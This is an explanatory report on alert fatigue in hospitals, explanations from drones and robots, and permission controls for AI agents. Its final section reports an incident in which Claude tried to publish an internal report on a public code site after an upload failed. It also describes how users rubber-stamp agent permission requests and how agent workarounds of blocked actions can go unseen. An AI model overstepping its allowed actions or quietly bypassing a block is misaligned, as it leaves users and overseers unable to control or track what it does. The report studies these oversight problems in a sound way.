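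Other circumstances made the dose seem less strange. According to EyeWorld, the nurse had previously given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a vein. Salber writes that the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the nurse later told Wachter she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills".

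The boy became anxious and mildly confused and said he felt numb all over. He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care. The hospital fired nobody and changed its software and procedures.

Fewer warnings might have made the doctor and pharmacist more likely to read these two, but the unit would still have been wrong. A designer could have addressed the original error by making the doctor choose the unit every time they placed an order.

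### Repetition or irrelevance?

Researchers have two main explanations for alert fatigue. One is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they encounter it. The other is overload, in which people receive so many alerts, most of them uninformative, that they lack the time or concentration to pick out the important ones. Changing the look of an old alert could regain clinicians' attention if desensitisation is the main cause, but if overload is, the hospital has to remove uninformative alerts. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses combines the two explanations in a definition, quoted in *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*, that describes a sensory overload resulting in desensitisation.

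Ancker and colleagues tested the two explanations using the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the system gave these clinicians 326,203 drug warnings and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders.

Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug warnings. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference to the acceptance rate.

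The researchers looked for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were getting used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65 showed this pattern, and many patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

The results support overload, or at least irrelevance, better than desensitisation. But they do not rule desensitisation out, because clinicians who receive thousands of pop-ups a year may already have stopped reading pop-ups in general. Response to a new reminder would then be poor from the first day instead of declining over time. Ancker and colleagues accept that this heavy exposure could have hidden a desensitisation effect. They also cite a study of pop-ups asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response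 rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which is hard to explain by overload alone. This may be because patients who take many drugs trigger more warnings and may also need more of the recommended care. The study also compared different clinicians, so it cannot show that removing one reminder per visit would raise a particular doctor's acceptance rate by an amount similar to the difference seen between clinicians.

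Some apparent fatigue may be clinicians sticking to a decision they have already made. When they had overridden a drug warning the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient, compared with 58.4% when they had first accepted it. A doctor who has considered a warning and rejected it for good reason has little to gain from considering it again at the next visit.

Interviews with hospital staff also suggest that irrelevant alerts contribute to fatigue. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* links fatigue to alerts that appear at the wrong time, such as a prompt about resuscitation wishes when a doctor has opened the record for another purpose. Some staff said they felt no fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts. A questionnaire that asked only about feeling tired of alerts would miss these staff, although they may be the most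 likely to overlook a true warning.

### Why an override can be right

Clinicians override many alerts because they have information that the software lacks. Eye surgeons told EyeWorld that eye drops often trigger warnings written for tablets containing the same drug, even though much less of the drug in drops reaches the rest of the body. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts it examined were correct in content, but many were nuisance alerts that did not matter for the patient concerned.

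Clinicians respond much better to some narrowly targeted warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about giving common painkillers to patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 warnings (63%). Acceptance was about the same in 2024 as in 2020, which gives no sign of desensitisation, but the warnings were too rare for many clinicians to have grown used to them.

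Most of the overrides involved patients who had used such painkillers before. Clinicians accepted 40% of the warnings for these patients and 96% for the rest. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. That reasoning is often sensible, but a longer course or a higher dose could still be unsafe.

An override rate cannot measure how many important warnings clinicians miss. Suppose two hospitals each produce 100 warnings, ten of them important, and clinicians at each hospital override 90. If clinicians at the first hospital act on the ten important warnings and those at the second act on ten trivial ones, both hospitals have an override rate of 90%, but the second has missed every important warning.

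To tell whether an override was appropriate, somebody has to check it against the patient's record. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of how often overrides occurred and whether they were appropriate. In an earlier study cited by Ancker and colleagues, experts examined overridden warnings about drug combinations. The only factor linked to wrong overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. This finding is stronger evidence than a high override rate that irrelevant alerts cause harm, because it concerns warnings that clinicians should have heeded.

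Error reports can also understate the problem. Wachter told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, about a study that attributed 6% of roughly 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He thought this was probably too low, because a reviewer may blame a clinician who ignores a correct warning after receiving 57 others that day.

### What happens when hospitals change the warnings

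The simplest remedy is to remove warnings that nobody needs. After a children's hospital removed irrelevant warnings about drug combinations, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to Ancker and colleagues. Removing warnings could produce this fall even if pharmacists paid no more attention than before. If they override 93 of 100 warnings and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will have 50 fewer interruptions and will override 43 of the remaining 50 warnings, which is 86%.

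Hospitals can fix badly programmed alerts without hiding a real danger. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that relied on old entries in a patient's list of diagnoses instead of the reason for admission. Another alert, meant for staff admitting a patient, also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Removing other warnings requires more judgement. Wachter recommends removing any that people always dismiss, but people can dismiss important warnings too, as the overdose showed.

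Hospitals can also rank warnings by severity and interrupt clinicians only for the serious ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a hospital that used three levels.

| Level | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

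The differences cannot be credited to the labels alone, because the levels covered different kinds of mistake and the top level was mandatory. The reminders had almost no effect, so the hospital might lose little by removing them. Non-interrupting alerts may work better elsewhere. All four studies of such alerts in Bell's review found improved prescribing, though none was a randomised trial.

Some systems require clinicians to give a reason before they override a warning. This is meant to make them think, but entering a reason can also become a habit. One doctor told EyeWorld that they always entered "Benefit outweighs risk" because clicking past the message was much easier than getting it removed. Users of AI agents can develop similar approval habits, as a later section describes. Requiring a reason probably works best when it is done rarely and somebody reads the answers.

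A hard stop prevents the order. In 2006 and 2007, researchers tested a "nearly hard stop" on 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. It was meant to keep them from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Septra. Penn Medicine, the health system involved, reports that clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

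The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients had not received a drug when they needed it. According to Bell and colleagues, some got the antibiotic late and others stopped receiving warfarin by accident. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm. The board was still right to worry, because delays in treating an infection or preventing a clot can be dangerous, and a trial with only 342 alerts was too small to show how often serious harm would follow.

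The Philadelphia rule blocked a combination that some patients needed. A hard stop is easier to justify for an order like the one in San Francisco, because a doctor would very rarely have a good reason to prescribe 39 times the usual dose. Even then, the message would have to identify the unit as the likely mistake, or the doctor might waste time looking for a way around the block.

Alerts can reduce dangerous drug combinations without blocking the order. Bell and colleagues include a randomised Dutch trial in which drug-interaction alerts reduced high-risk combinations and patients spent less time in intensive care.

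The newest proposal is to let software learn which warnings to hide. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes filters that learn how each prescriber responds to alerts, and reports that single-site studies have found them feasible. Feasibility is little evidence that patients are safer. A filter trained on clicks will learn to hide the warnings a doctor usually ignores, including those the doctor is wrong to ignore. Training it on experts' judgements of past overrides would avoid this, but would take far more work.

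### Bedside alarms

Monitors produce far more alerts than ordering software. Wachter puts the total for UCSF's intensive care monitors at 2.5 million a month, though only some of these make a sound. *Exploring the factors influencing alarm fatigue in intensive care units nurses* cites an estimate of up to 987 heart-monitor alerts a day in a single unit.

Recent papers often repeat that 85 to 99% of monitor alarms are false or clinically insignificant, a figure that *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* attributes to a 2013 notice from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. The figure combines two problems that need different solutions. Better equipment might prevent false alarms, such as those caused by a loose sensor. The hospital could prevent nuisance alerts, such as those caused by a brief, harmless rise in heart rate, by changing the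 alarm limit or adding a short delay.

Missed alarms have killed patients. The Joint Commission's database recorded 98 harmful events related to alarm fatigue between 2009 and 2012, including 80 deaths. According to EyeWorld, a *Boston Globe* investigation found more than 200 deaths linked to unheeded monitor alarms between 2005 and 2010. These counts do not give a rate, and nurses may fail to respond to an alarm because the ward is short-staffed as well as because they have grown used to the sound.

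Measured response times are less worrying. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The two busier departments averaged one every 30 seconds. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds, so they prioritized the serious ones.

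Staff responded only slightly more slowly when alarms became more frequent. An extra 128 alarms an hour, enough to roughly double the total in the busier departments, added one second to the typical response to a high-severity alarm. For low-severity alarms, fewer than five extra an hour added a second. This is evidence against a severe hour-by-hour overload, but it cannot show whether staff had become less responsive over several years. Confirming an alarm also doesn't mean that anyone examined the patient, because a nurse can silence a monitor without doing so.

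Alerting by exception, in which an alarm sounds only when something is wrong, depends on silence being normal. Constant alarms can make silence a sign of trouble instead. When an interviewer asked an intensive care nurse what would make her fear for a patient, she answered, "Silence." Wachter quotes her explanation: "If there were no alarms going off, then I'd be really worried."

Wachter proposes that monitors compare their measurements before sounding an alarm. The movement of a child brushing their teeth can make a heart monitor register 200 beats a minute. If the child's blood pressure has not changed, the reading is almost certainly wrong, and a combined system could stay silent. This would remove false alarms without raising the alarm limit, but a faulty blood-pressure reading could then suppress a true heart alarm.

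Since 2014, the Joint Commission has also made alarm safety a national goal. It expects hospitals to identify their most important alarms and set rules on who may change or disable them. Those rules will matter more as monitoring spreads to ordinary wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable sensors, and 30 reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work. In some of them, hospitals had switched the alarms off or avoided using them because nurses had previously been unable to cope with the number of alarms.

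## Explaining the machine's behaviour in advance: experiments with drones and robots

A drone or robot that plans its own movements can explain an action before taking it. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* after misjudging autonomous agents they were developing at SRI International, a research institute in California, for teams of people and machines. An agent would sometimes turn away from its destination without warning, and the developers' first thought was almost always that something had gone wrong with it. When they looked closer, they found a good reason, such as an unexpected event or a more urgent task.

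The developers knew these agents better than any operator would, so training alone probably cannot prevent the mistake. A display of the agents' current plans helped only somewhat. Gervasio and colleagues therefore argue that an agent should predict when it is about to surprise someone and explain its reason before it acts. For example, a firefighting drone could announce that it is diverting to a fire that is growing faster than expected. The operator would then understand the change of course and still have time to send a different drone. The operator still has to notice the announcement, however, and the one at Cardigan Bay overlooked or ignored the alerts.

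### Seven predictable surprises

To predict a surprise, the software needs an estimate of what the operator expects. Gervasio and colleagues list common expectations that an agent might violate, instead of modelling each person's beliefs in full. Each violation triggers an explanation.

| Trigger | What the person expects | Example of a surprise to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from past behaviour | The agent will act as it did in similar situations | A drone abandons a rescue because its engine is on fire |
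| Unusual situation | Normal operation | A drone carrying civilians stops to fight a fire that is blocking another drone's urgent evacuation |
| Limits of the person's knowledge | The agent has the same information as the person | A navigation app picks an odd route because of traffic the driver cannot see |
| Violated preference | The agent will follow its stated preferences | A drone enters a no-fly zone to avoid dangerous winds |
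| Equivalent options | The agent will choose the obvious action | A drone fights one fire before another, although the reverse order would work as well |
| Change of plan | The agent will keep to its plan | A drone rescues the fifth group before the fourth because the fire near the fifth is growing faster |
| Indirect route | The agent will move towards its goal | A drone flies away from the fires to collect equipment from a depot |

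Software can check for some of these triggers with data it already has. It can compare an action with logs of earlier missions, or compare the drone's actual destination with the one its heading suggests. The barn drone's stop would match at least two triggers, because it changes the plan and results from an airspace closure the operator does not know about. In the no-fly-zone example, the drone breaks a rule to stay safe. A policy manager like COMPACT might prevent the violation, and the operator would then need to know why the drone was flying through dangerous winds.

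Only four people tested the proposal. They looked at snapshots of a fictional firefighting and rescue mission and tried to work out what the drones were doing. In one condition they could see the drones' assignments and ask basic questions, and in the other they also received pop-ups explaining some decisions in advance. All four found the pop-ups useful, and one called them "very helpful, particularly anything that was counterintuitive or represented a big change". Such a small study can show that people like the idea, but not how much it improves their decisions.

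### Which explanations people want

A larger survey supports the link between surprise and wanting an explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 people written descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In one, a person asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, ignoring the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale more than tripled the odds that a participant wanted an explanation.

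The participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5. Explanations that named the circumstances behind the action scored highest, averaging 4.38. In the dishwasher example, the circumstance is that the robot cannot open the door while holding cups. Long accounts of everything the robot believed scored 3.88. Explanations that gave only the action or the general goal scored about 1.5 and 1.6. The "Back to base" label in the Toulouse experiments was of this low-scoring kind, since it gave the robot's new action without the reason.

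Wang and colleagues also programmed a robot to decide when to explain itself. The robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect to follow each step. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and then adds it, so the person does not hear the same explanation repeatedly. This should limit nuisance alerts, but it works only if the person took in the first explanation. Someone who was out of the room will get no explanation the next time and will be surprised by the action.

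People may want an explanation and feel better after hearing it without judging the machine any more accurately. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a game with a robot that did something to damage their trust and explained itself to half of them. Trust fell in both groups, but by the end it had recovered to an average of 7.89 in the group that heard the explanation, close to its earlier level, and to only 6.21 in the other. That recovery is welcome if the robot deserved to be trusted, but otherwise the explanation made matters worse.

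### When the drone was wrong

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 90-second recordings of simulated search missions to 78 people recruited online and seven people with drone experience. The online participants watched one recording each, and those with drone experience watched all five. A pop-up beside each drone on the map named the event it had detected and its response, and some of these explanations were mistaken.

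In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. The online participants scored only 23% on questions about the mission's status, which covered the conditions, the drone's movements and whether its actions were justified. They scored 62.5% for a recording in which a drone correctly detected mist and flew lower and slower. Five of the seven experts also believed the first drone had found a person.

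Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' errors. Their experiment cannot establish this, because nobody watched the recordings without explanations. The two recordings also showed different events, and the drone's false sighting of a person may have been harder to check than the mist. Ten of the people who watched the mistaken drone said that objects in the video were hard to recognise, compared with one who watched the mist. Most of the online participants in both groups had looked at the video or said they wanted to. Their failure therefore seems at least partly due to a picture that was hard to interpret.

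More detail did not help when two drones reported events at once. With short pop-ups, 64% of the online participants understood both events, compared with 48% when a box with more details appeared. Only about 16 people on average watched each recording, so the difference could be due to chance. But participants also complained that events happened too fast and that there was too much to read.

The researchers had tried to prevent this overload by showing the detailed box only when a drone's confidence in its decision was low. That rule fails when a drone makes a wrong decision with high confidence. In the recording with short pop-ups, one drone reported mist where there was none, and its confidence was high enough that the detailed box did not appear. Only two of the seven experts noticed the mistake.

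### A reason that helped and a detail that did harm

Unlike the drone study, a US Army experiment had a comparison group. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* by Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats on its cameras. A software agent made 18 recommendations to leave the planned route, six of which were wrong. Icons on a map marked possible hazards along the route, and messages from a commander reported whether each hazard was real or had cleared.

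One group saw only the recommendations and accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones. A second group also saw the reason for each recommendation, such as dense fog, and accepted an average of 1.14. The third group saw the reason and the age of the report it was based on, and accepted an average of 2.65. Fifteen of the 17 people who accepted no wrong recommendations were in the two groups that saw reasons.

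The reason probably helped because participants could check it. Someone who read that the convoy should turn because of fog could look for a message that the fog had cleared. The age of the report was harder to use, because a participant who learned that a report was six hours old still did not know whether the fog was there. Wright and colleagues call the report's age ambiguous for the operator, and found that showing it also reduced overall performance on the routing task. In a companion analysis of eye movements, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, they concluded that people who saw no reasons were likely to have been complacent, and that those who saw the most information were more likely to have been overwhelmed.

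In a second experiment, participants could also see the hazards on the alternative route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. An explanation may add little when the operator can already see which option is safer.

### Warnings and the urge to take over

An explanation also affects when an operator steps in. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues at Aalborg University in Denmark studied this in *Show Me What's Wrong* (2024), using warnings that gave no reasons. They analysed results from 21 people who each monitored three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to stray from its path. If the participant did nothing for six seconds, the robot either returned by itself or stopped. In half of the runs, an orange icon in a list beside the map marked each robot that had strayed.

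With six robots, the icons cut the average reaction time by about two seconds, and the median number of robots that stopped completely fell from two to zero. But more than half of the participants said that with the icons, they used the map mainly to steer robots back and no longer to check on them. One described fixing a robot and returning to the list to find that another had gone astray.

About 81% of the participants said they tried to redirect straying robots by hand instead of waiting to see if they recovered. Bahodi and colleagues attribute this mainly to distrust, because participants could not tell which robots would correct themselves. The scoring also encouraged it, since a straying robot earned half the normal points and a stopped one earned none. With six robots and no icons, a median of 18% of the straying robots recovered without help. In every other condition the median was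 zero, because participants usually redirected the robots before they could recover.

One participant asked for a prediction of how likely each robot was to recover, which would have addressed the uncertainty. If an icon shows only that there is a problem, the operator may take over even when the machine is about to solve it. For a drone at a boundary, a useful message would include what the drone will do next and whether the operator needs to act.

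Making machines more reliable may not reduce the urge to intervene. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) started from the idea that people's corrections of a robot depend on how much they trust it, but several results were the opposite of what it predicted. The researchers suggest that people expect a lot of a highly competent robot and intervene at any sign that it may fall short, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. If so, operators may be quick to intervene the first time a drone that has flown perfectly for months stops at a boundary.

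### The same words from a faulty machine

Suppose the barn drone's position estimate is wrong by 500 metres. It stops in the wrong place and gives the same explanation as before, that there is closed airspace ahead. This message rightly reassures an operator when the drone is working properly, but here it leads them to think that a faulty drone is working.

In this invented example, a drone stops 100 times, 80 times correctly and 20 times because of a position error. Without an explanation, the operator accepts half of the correct stops and half of the faulty ones. With a message the operator cannot check, acceptance rises to 90% for both. With evidence the operator can check, acceptance also rises to 90% for correct stops but falls to 30% for faulty ones.

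| What the operator receives | Correct stops accepted, out of 80 | Faulty stops accepted, out of 20 | Correct judgements, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A message the operator cannot check | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| A message with evidence the operator can check | 72 | 6 | 86 |

The message that the operator cannot check raises correct judgements from 50 to 74, but it does not make the operator better at telling a correct stop from a faulty one. The score improves only because the drone is usually right and the operator now accepts almost every stop, including eight more of the faulty ones. An experiment can detect this only if it varies both whether the machine is right and whether it gives an explanation.

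### What recent experiments on AI advice found

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 meet that requirement, but they test advice from AI systems rather than drone behaviour. Most found that explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed more often with a chatbot-style AI's answers, both correct and incorrect, when it explained them. When the AI gave an explanation without citing sources, participants answered correctly 78.2% of the time if the AI was right and 17.2% of the time if it was wrong.

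*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on the AI. Much of the extra reliance occurred when the AI's prediction was wrong, so people became less able to tell good predictions from bad ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations increased people's confidence but did not make their decisions more accurate than when they saw only the AI's prediction.

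*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) illustrates the problem with overall scores. In this experiment, people given explanations rightly followed or rightly rejected the advice more often, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Their acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. But the researchers detected no difference between the effects on correct and incorrect advice, and they warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

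People have some ability to tell when an AI's suggestion is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who had first disagreed with an AI switched to its suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. The question is whether an explanation can widen that gap.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of explaining an AI's answer. People accepted 58% of the wrong answers when they saw the AI's reasoning and 54% when they saw an argument in favour of its answer. Showing arguments both for and against the answer was the only format that led people to accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone.

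These results may not transfer directly to drones. A person reading an answer usually has time to think, and a delay doesn't cause a crash. None of the experiments involved a machine that had stopped because of a rule. The convoy experiment is closer to an operator's work, and in it, giving people reasons did make them accept wrong advice less often. The two sets of results are compatible if explanations improve judgement mainly when they give people something to test, such as a hazard to look up or an argument against the answer.

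### Evidence, counter-arguments and overrides

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend helping the operator check what the machine has detected, for instance by showing the video frames that led a drone to identify a person. They expect this to work better than a confidence score, though they have not compared the two. For the barn drone, the equivalent would be to show a map of the closed strip, name the authority that closed it and give the time it reopens. A reopening time is easier to use than the age of a report because the operator does not have to guess whether the closure still applies.

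The evidence must also be independent of the possible fault. If the drone's position reading is wrong, its map will still show it at the edge of the strip and seem to confirm the explanation. A live camera picture of a road junction or a pond would let the operator compare the drone's real surroundings with the map.

Specific explanations can make people uneasy when they reveal a system's mistakes. In *A Transparency Paradox?* by Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), 39 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions aloud. Passengers could check a specific explanation, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", against the view ahead, while vaguer explanations hid errors. Passengers felt more anxious and less safe when the specific explanations often named the wrong object than when they rarely did.

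Some of those errors were harmless, such as mistaking a van for a bus, and the passengers could not take control anyway, so it may be reasonable to hide such errors from them. But an operator who can intervene needs to know about errors, and Omeiza and colleagues accept that knowing about them could help a remote operator recognise when to take over.

An explanation can also expose a fault by giving reasons for and against the machine's action. The barn drone could report that a published closure supports the stop, but poor satellite reception makes its position uncertain. This takes longer to read, and participants in the drone study could correctly report only about four details of a mission on average. An operator usually has time to read two sentences while a drone hovers, but cockpit messages explaining an autopilot's behaviour have to be shorter.

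Gervasio and colleagues suggest that an agent unsure of its best action should explain why it needs help and let the operator confirm or override the action. People do respond to a clear request. In one of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's recordings, a drone could not return to base safely and a blinking icon signalled the need for manual control. Six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. But this works only if the machine can detect that something is wrong, and the drone that followed an object it had mistaken for a person made no such request.

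A permanent override button would also let operators correct errors that the machine makes with high confidence, but the Aalborg results suggest that they would also override machines that were about to act correctly. At an airspace boundary, a designer could instead let the operator challenge the drone's stop without overriding it. The operator could make the drone check its position against a second source or send the controller a request for permission to cross.

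## AI agents: permission requests, blocked actions and users who misread them

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps by running commands, changing files or using websites. It may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, while a drone might need to ask a controller once in a flight. The user sets a goal in ordinary language and usually doesn't know which steps the agent will choose, so a rule that blocks one of them can come as a surprise.

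### What the user sees

An AI agent may ask for permission, a rule may block one of its tools, or a safeguard may refuse the whole request or pass it to another model. The table shows how these controls worked in late 2026 for Claude, the US company Anthropic's family of models. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers.

| Constraint | What happens | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | With manual approval on, Claude Code pauses before it runs a command | The command, and a choice to approve or reject it |
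| Blocked tool | An automated check stops a risky action and returns the reason to the agent | Usually a different approach or a question from the agent; after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, permission requests |
| Change of model | A safeguard stops a request, for example one about building malware, and sends it to a less capable model | A notice of the switch, and a label naming the model that answered |
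| Refusal | A safeguard stops an attempt to extract the model's reasoning | A blocked request, with no answer from another model |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that Claude Code used to ask by default before running any command or changing any file. A newer setting, auto mode, uses an automated check. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, explains that when the check blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer path rather than work around the rule. Because the reason goes to the agent first, the user may notice only that the agent has taken a less direct approach.

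The notice of a model switch can also confuse users. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the safeguards check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. Someone who missed the notice and the label could work with weaker answers for an hour and conclude that the product had got worse.

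For programmers who connect their own software to Claude, automatic switching is off unless they set it up. A blocked request returns code 200, which normally means success on the web, and the reason for stopping appears inside the response. Software that checks only for error codes could treat the block as a finished answer.

OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval. It also advises them to make the agent "fail closed", meaning that it should stop if the review system is unavailable. This is sensible, but the agent then stops both because a rule requires it and because the review system has failed. A message that mentioned only the rule would leave the user waiting for an approval that nobody could give.

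### How often people approve requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had reported 93% a few months earlier. Like doctors' high override rates, these figures don't prove carelessness, because most of the requests concern harmless commands and deserve approval. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't accept everything.

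Researchers can learn more by planting a request that users should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

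The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic was also testing its own product. And because the test compared only responses to dangerous commands, a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had measured wrongful blocking in earlier tests, where the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded that relying on the check is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

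Academic surveys suggest that such careful people are a minority, or at best about half. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that close checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their care in surveys, but 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

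Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Sixty-four per cent said they often did so for at least one kind. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) and the rest (67%). A developer can therefore review code carefully and still approve, without close review, a command that deletes data or exposes a password. Such a command may leave no trace in the code.

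Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

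Some permission requests don't show users what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains, which the user can't see from the request.

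Plainer language may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action. Another could set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

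The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with about 40% in the group that approved each action. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help even though it exceeded the task. The designs also differed in several ways, so Yan does not attribute the result to any single feature.

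### Fewer requests and more blocks

Anthropic responded by asking users for permission less often. It introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026, made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and announced in October that most other Claude apps would follow. Users had already been avoiding permission requests less safely, by starting a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks turned off altogether.

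Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users in the two modes may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the change than it appears.

When an agent asks for permission less often, users have more unexplained behaviour to interpret. At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check stopped it and asked the user what to do next. When an agent finds another way without telling the user, the user sees only the result. Anthropic's announcement includes no figures on how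 many users notice or understand blocks.

Users may not notice when an agent's workaround leaves part of the job undone. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, visibly failing or wrong in a way that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

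### Safeguards that looked like faults

The best-documented dispute began in September 2025, when paying ChatGPT users found that a model they had not chosen was answering some of their messages. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes complaints that this happened whenever a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user writing as lex-au, dates the discovery to 27 September, when an investigation posted on X reported that a hidden switch was sending messages to an undocumented model.

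The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" for sensitive and emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system switched models temporarily, for single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". OpenAI had announced something similar earlier that month, but for moments of "acute distress", which The Decoder notes is a narrower category.

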